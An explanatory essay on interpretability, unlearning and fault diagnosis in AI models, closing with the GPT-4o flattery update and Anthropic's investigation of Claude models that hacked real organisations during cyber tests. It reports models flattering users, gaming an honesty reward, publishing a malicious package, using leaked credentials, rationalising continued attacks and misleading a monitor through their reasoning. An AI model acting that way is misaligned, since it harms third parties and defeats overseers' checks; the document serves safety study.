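0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A is the best accuracy any reader could reach with the information in brackets. D is the decisions the reader has seen, V is the model's explanation of itself, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds to D, V and X about Y, the model's decision on a new case X. If W adds none, even an ideal reader gains nothing from it.

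Knowing what sort of rule to look for was almost as useful as looking inside the model. Without using any tool, a simple program that took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples got between 76.3% and 78.5% right. The program used the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which the agents didn't know. Choosing the cases at random also makes the task harder than many real audits. For example, a colleague who suspected the form could test this by running the loan model on the refused woman's application twice, once through each form.

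### Turning internal activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, the tools introduced earlier for describing activations in words, have had better results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score how closely the activation rebuilt from a description matches the original, using the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is an average over many activations, h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect rebuilding. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

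Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on a model with the hidden motive from the 2025 auditing game. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen partly because it didn't know about the original game. The autoencoder was trained only on general text, not on the invented documents. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in fewer than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read a description of the model's activity that mentioned "known reward model biases".

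This is a clear improvement over a relevant baseline, though the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had an advantage, because they read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not the motive that connected them. Auditors of a model with an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

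The autoencoder made no difference when the agents could search only the text from the model's first stage of training. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. The rate of these stayed about the same throughout training, although the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than details, and trusted a claim more if it recurred at several points in the text. They recommend confirming important findings by other methods.

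*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that natural language autoencoders do more than paraphrase the model's input, which sceptics doubt. Three models were each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three read exactly the same text, but the autoencoder produced a different answer for each, so it must have used something other than the text.

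Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show how much the benefit of explanations depends on the reader. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen. An auditor with a strong model available might therefore learn more by giving that model the text than by reading descriptions of the weaker model's activations.

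More training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's main tests improved over the first 100 training steps, but by step 500 some had fallen, including those for identifying the period of a book and revealing the method behind a maths answer. Training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, which may not be the ones an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised that score. Unlike the hint's presence in the text, its effect depends on what the model would have answered without it, and the activations may contain little information about that.

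### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their program ran language models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picked out surprising answers. An AI agent then edited the prompts and ran the models again to find what had caused each one.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, had to explain code that picks random numbers. The code contained a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled it.

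Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 answered them from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the tools helped. Across different settings, on 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agents based on models from OpenAI and Google gave broadly the same result.

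These tools had all helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the games are easier because planting a behaviour leaves something out of place inside the model. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the code example, the cause was visible in the prompt. The tools usually reported both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never reported that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder reported the causal link for only 0.6% of the questions where the edit did change the behaviour.

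The agent could only read the model's internal activity, because changing the prompt would have given the agent the answer. Anyone who can run the model can make an edit and see the result instead of predicting it, so the test is a stand-in for harder cases. It also leaves open whether tools that trace a circuit or intervene on the network would help, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them.

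Some researchers think that tools for reading activations are most useful for suggesting causes that nobody has thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and well before the model began to write in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

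Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary for this. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without revealing the cause or providing the activations, and asked for five possible explanations. The right one was among the first three in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. Three other cases from the same paper gave similar results. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have helped the models. But if a model can usually guess the cause, the main difficulty is telling the right guess from the wrong ones.

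When a behaviour depends on the prompt, an engineer can often find the cause by making further edits, and a complete investigation costs about one or two dollars. If a model behaved well, finding out whether it did so because it detected the test without mentioning it is much harder, since an edit that makes the test more realistic may change other things too. Tools for reading activations would be most valuable in cases like this, but their results are also hardest to check there.

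## Whether knowing the cause helps to repair the fault

Once the lender's engineer has traced the refusal to the form B term, she knows where to make the repair, because deleting the term ends the refusal. In a large network, finding the cause may not show where to make the repair. When Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 on facts stored in language models, it mostly did not.

### Where a model keeps a fact and where to change it

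Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compares two measurements. One comes from *causal tracing*, a method for locating a fact. Researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. Then they run the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which makes the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they keep the noise but restore the original activity at one of the network's layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that layer was carrying information about the fact:

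tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, layer restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

The other measurement is how well an edit works. Researchers change the weights of one layer to make the model answer "Paris", and calculate how much of the possible increase they achieved:

edit success = (p_after(Paris) − p_before(Paris)) / (1 − p_before(Paris))

In a hypothetical example, if restoring a layer raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.50, the layer's tracing effect is 0.40. If editing the same layer raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the edit's success is about 0.90.

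Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to make an edit by checking whether edits work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often worked well in layers with small tracing effects, and a layer's position in the network predicted success much better than its tracing effect did. Tracing was somewhat informative for one of the other kinds of edit they tried, which had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, but the layer's position still predicted success far better.

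One possible reason is that tracing looks for the part of a model that produces the present answer, but an edit can override that answer from many places. In the loan model, for example, the engineer could leave the −4 alone and add a line at the end of the program that gives four points back to anyone who used form B. This changes the same ten decisions as deleting the term. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited part stored the fact.

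Removing a fact is harder than overriding it, partly because many neurons contribute to each fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models to see which ones a fact depended on. According to a Chinese press report on their work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), removing a fact required switching off between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

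But knowing what a neuron does doesn't make it safe to remove. One neuron adds the name "John" in answers to questions about both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An engineer who removed it to make the model forget the program might also damage an answer about the Bible. Intervening can also introduce a new error. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that the model used to name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

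### Repairs through features inside the model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of repairs that worked through a model's internal concepts. One uses a *concept bottleneck model* for knee X-rays. The model first estimates features that doctors have chosen, such as whether there is a bone spur, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that estimate and have the model recalculate. Koh and colleagues (2020) reported that such corrections significantly improved the predictions.

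The doctor has repaired only one prediction, though. The part of the model that detects bone spurs is unchanged and may miss the next one too. The method also needs experts to choose the concepts before training, and Lee and colleagues note that these concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

Another example is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for models that write code. Its developers improved a model's results by adjusting the features for regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. Nobody had to choose these features in advance, so this method is closer to what an engineer would want for an ordinary language model.

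Lee and colleagues think such successes are hard to repeat, for three reasons. They apply them to causal explanations of networks in general and use sparse autoencoders as their main case:

- Features are often *unspecific*, so that changing one affects several behaviours.
- They are often *inconsistent*, so that the same change works on one input and fails on a similar one.
- They are often *underdetermined*, because several features seem to influence the same behaviour and nothing shows which of them is the real cause.

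They illustrate the last problem with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on a person's gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and tests on similar sentences could not distinguish the two. Silencing the neuron might remove a bias if it represents "doctor", but would damage the model's grammar if it represents "male". An engineer has to test the neuron on sentences that break the pattern to know whether she has found a fault.

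Inconsistency also makes a repair hard to rely on after release. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. A repair that used this feature might pass every test in a chat window but fail when the model reads a web page.

Studies of erasing knowledge from models have had mixed results. In one study, summarised by MATS, an AI safety research and training programme, researchers made a model forget several topics by intervening on many sparse-autoencoder features at once. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that retrains the model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with PISCES, which breaks down the weights into readable features and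 permanently removes those related to a concept. It reduced accuracy on the unwanted concept to as little as 7.7%, only a modest improvement on the best existing methods, but it was up to 31% better at preserving other knowledge and up to 38% more robust.

These are best cases, but they suggest that locating a concept can make a repair more precise, even if other methods suppress the concept almost as well. This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found, because they mostly studied where an engineer could overwrite an old answer. PISCES is designed to remove the old knowledge, which requires finding it first.

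### When the failure stops and the fault remains

Suppose the engineer adds the line that gives back four points, and the lender also uses the score to set interest rates. If the program sets the rate before it reaches the new line, the woman gets her loan but pays the rate of someone who scored −1. Because the refusals have stopped, a test of the refusals would show that the repair had worked, even though the penalty is still in the model.

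The same thing seems to happen with *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget something, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Developers often check it by asking the model questions about the topic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had got right before the unlearning. A low score on such questions was therefore poor evidence that a model had forgotten.

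*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. It distinguishes the information about a sensitive subject that appears in a model's output from the information that remains in its internal activity. The amount in the output depends on the last part of the network, which turns internal activity into words, while the amount that remains inside depends on the earlier parts. Training can therefore bring the visible amount close to zero while barely changing the rest of the network.

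Image classifiers show a similar gap. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), three versions of unlearning reduced a classifier's accuracy on one kind of object to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, researchers could still easily recover that kind from the classifier's internal features. But this test can give false alarms. On a set with a hundred kinds, they could partly recover a kind even from a classifier retrained without it, because similar-looking objects produce similar features. Researchers therefore need to compare the classifier with one that was never trained on that kind.

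That comparison is the basis of a stricter check. Formal definitions of unlearning use a number, ε, for how easily somebody could distinguish a model that has unlearned some data from one that never had it. Smaller values mean better forgetting. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) estimate a lower bound on ε by trying to infer from a model whether particular examples were in its training data. The estimates were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee but large for several methods without one, which had therefore unlearned poorly. A large estimate refutes a developer's claim that a model has forgotten the data, but a small one doesn't prove the claim, because a better way of identifying training examples might produce a larger estimate.

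Whether hiding the knowledge is enough depends on who might look for it. It may be enough for a chatbot whose users can only type questions, but it is much weaker protection if people can download the weights and train the model further. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, note that knowledge often comes back after carefully chosen prompts or some retraining. They suspect this is partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, where a model first turns words into numbers. If so, the repairs fail partly because engineers have found only part of the fault.

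Developers could avoid the search by deciding during training where the knowledge will go. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two such projects. One confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of weights so that developers can remove it later, and the other puts it in modules they can switch on and off. Anthropic has not tried its method, GRAM, on any Claude model or at the scale of its largest models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. As with the knee X-rays, knowing the location helps here because someone designed the model around it.

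### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Nobody deliberately introduces the faults in a released product, and its developers may have to act before they understand them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

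OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company looked for the cause by reviewing what it had changed in training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment.

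The update as a whole passes Zeller's test for a cause, because restoring the old version ended the problem. But the rollback didn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI could have retrained the model leaving out one change at a time, but it described no such experiment. The retraining would have been expensive and might not have identified a single cause. If the changes caused the flattery only in combination, leaving out any one of several might have prevented it.

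OpenAI also explained why its checks had missed the problem. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured flattery. The update did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is people's judgement.

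A rollback is a quick and fairly safe repair because the company already knows how the old version behaves, but the fault will return if the company repeats the same training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback that addressed this problem. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed training from the earlier point. This repair required a good idea of which tasks had caused the habits, but not knowledge of which neurons were involved.

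OpenAI later tried to trace bad answers to features inside a model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a bad answer rather than an acceptable answer to the same prompt. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the features that contributed most to see whether the behaviour changed. This tested an internal cause directly, which the GPT-4o investigation did not do. However, it was a research study, and OpenAI did not use it to repair the 2025 update. Finding a feature linked to flattery also wouldn't show which reward had strengthened it, which OpenAI would need to know before training the next version.

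### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test asked a model to find a secret on a machine belonging to an invented company. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

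In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had believed everything it encountered was part of a simulation, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of Claude's values. That account fitted Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said that it should not have made it "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

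In between, researchers had run experiments on the records of the incidents. They took a record up to a chosen moment, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times:

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which it kept acting against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
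| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the internet was a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop more often. These signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but made no clear difference to what it did. Only the plain statement stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems, but during the incident the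 model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so only evidence about permission mattered. An internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was a real company, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when they let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of losing its original target. The same mistake in the test setup had therefore exposed several faults, and a repair for one model might not have worked for another.

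Researchers also examined the models' internals using natural language autoencoders. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 had written that the environment was simulated, but the autoencoders' output described it as real during 44 of them. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. Other descriptions, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only have summarised the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The experiments with edited records contributed far more to the diagnosis and required no access to the model's internals.

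### From a diagnosis to a better model

Those experiments show what influenced the models during the incidents, but Anthropic also wanted to know how training had produced the behaviour. It found no single root cause, but it did find one decision that probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't legitimately succeed. Staff found the other version more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it.

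Anthropic later tested the effect of such practice. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, continued training it with more of these tasks, and compared it with the finished model. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the finished model and 2.8 for the copy with extra practice. This is better evidence than a list of changes to an update, because the researchers intervened on the training itself. However, it is stronger evidence that the practice works than that the diagnosis was right, since extra practice could reduce biased reasoning whatever had caused it.

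Another experiment tested a suspected cause by training a Claude model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the attack by OpenAI's models, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested ever did. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this kind of recklessness, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

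To check whether newer models were better, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test with no permitted solution. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company and took such an action 22% of the time. The newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The newer models took these actions only when they had correctly described the environment as fake, so Anthropic doesn't know how well the results predict what they would do on the real internet.

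The investigation also exposed a fault in the company's monitoring. One monitor, a language model that reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it into concluding that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Repairing a model and answering for what it did

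Lindsey says such incidents have made forensic investigation, finding root causes and clear public communication more pressing needs. One investigation can serve all three, but many of its parts serve only one. Anthropic's most urgent repair was to seal off its tests from the internet and block escape attempts as they happened, which it could do without knowing what Claude believed. The July explanation was good enough for that repair even though part of it was wrong.

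Anthropic had written that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulations, but this explanation was not good enough as a justification. The distinction matters to the organisations the models broke into, because it bears on whether the models behaved acceptably and only the setup was at fault. The experiments with edited records weakened that defence. They also helped with understanding and repair by showing which evidence changed each model's behaviour. Anthropic had already advised its testing partners in August to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and the results for Opus 4.7 support giving models explicit prohibitions. But when researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if it came three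 steps earlier. A prohibition at the start of a long task may therefore not be enough.

People could judge the flattering version of GPT-4o with much less information. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published rules for its models have a section against flattery. Anyone could compare the model's answers with that standard without knowing about reward signals. Knowing the cause was more useful for judging the company. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", and he welcomed the second because it resembled a good report on a service failure. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers, which no study of the model's internals could have revealed. Anthropic's account of choosing between two versions of Mythos 5 was useful in the same way.

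Both companies were investigating themselves, so, like the lender, they had some freedom to choose which true explanation to give. Anthropic's first review also missed an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can analyse it. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.
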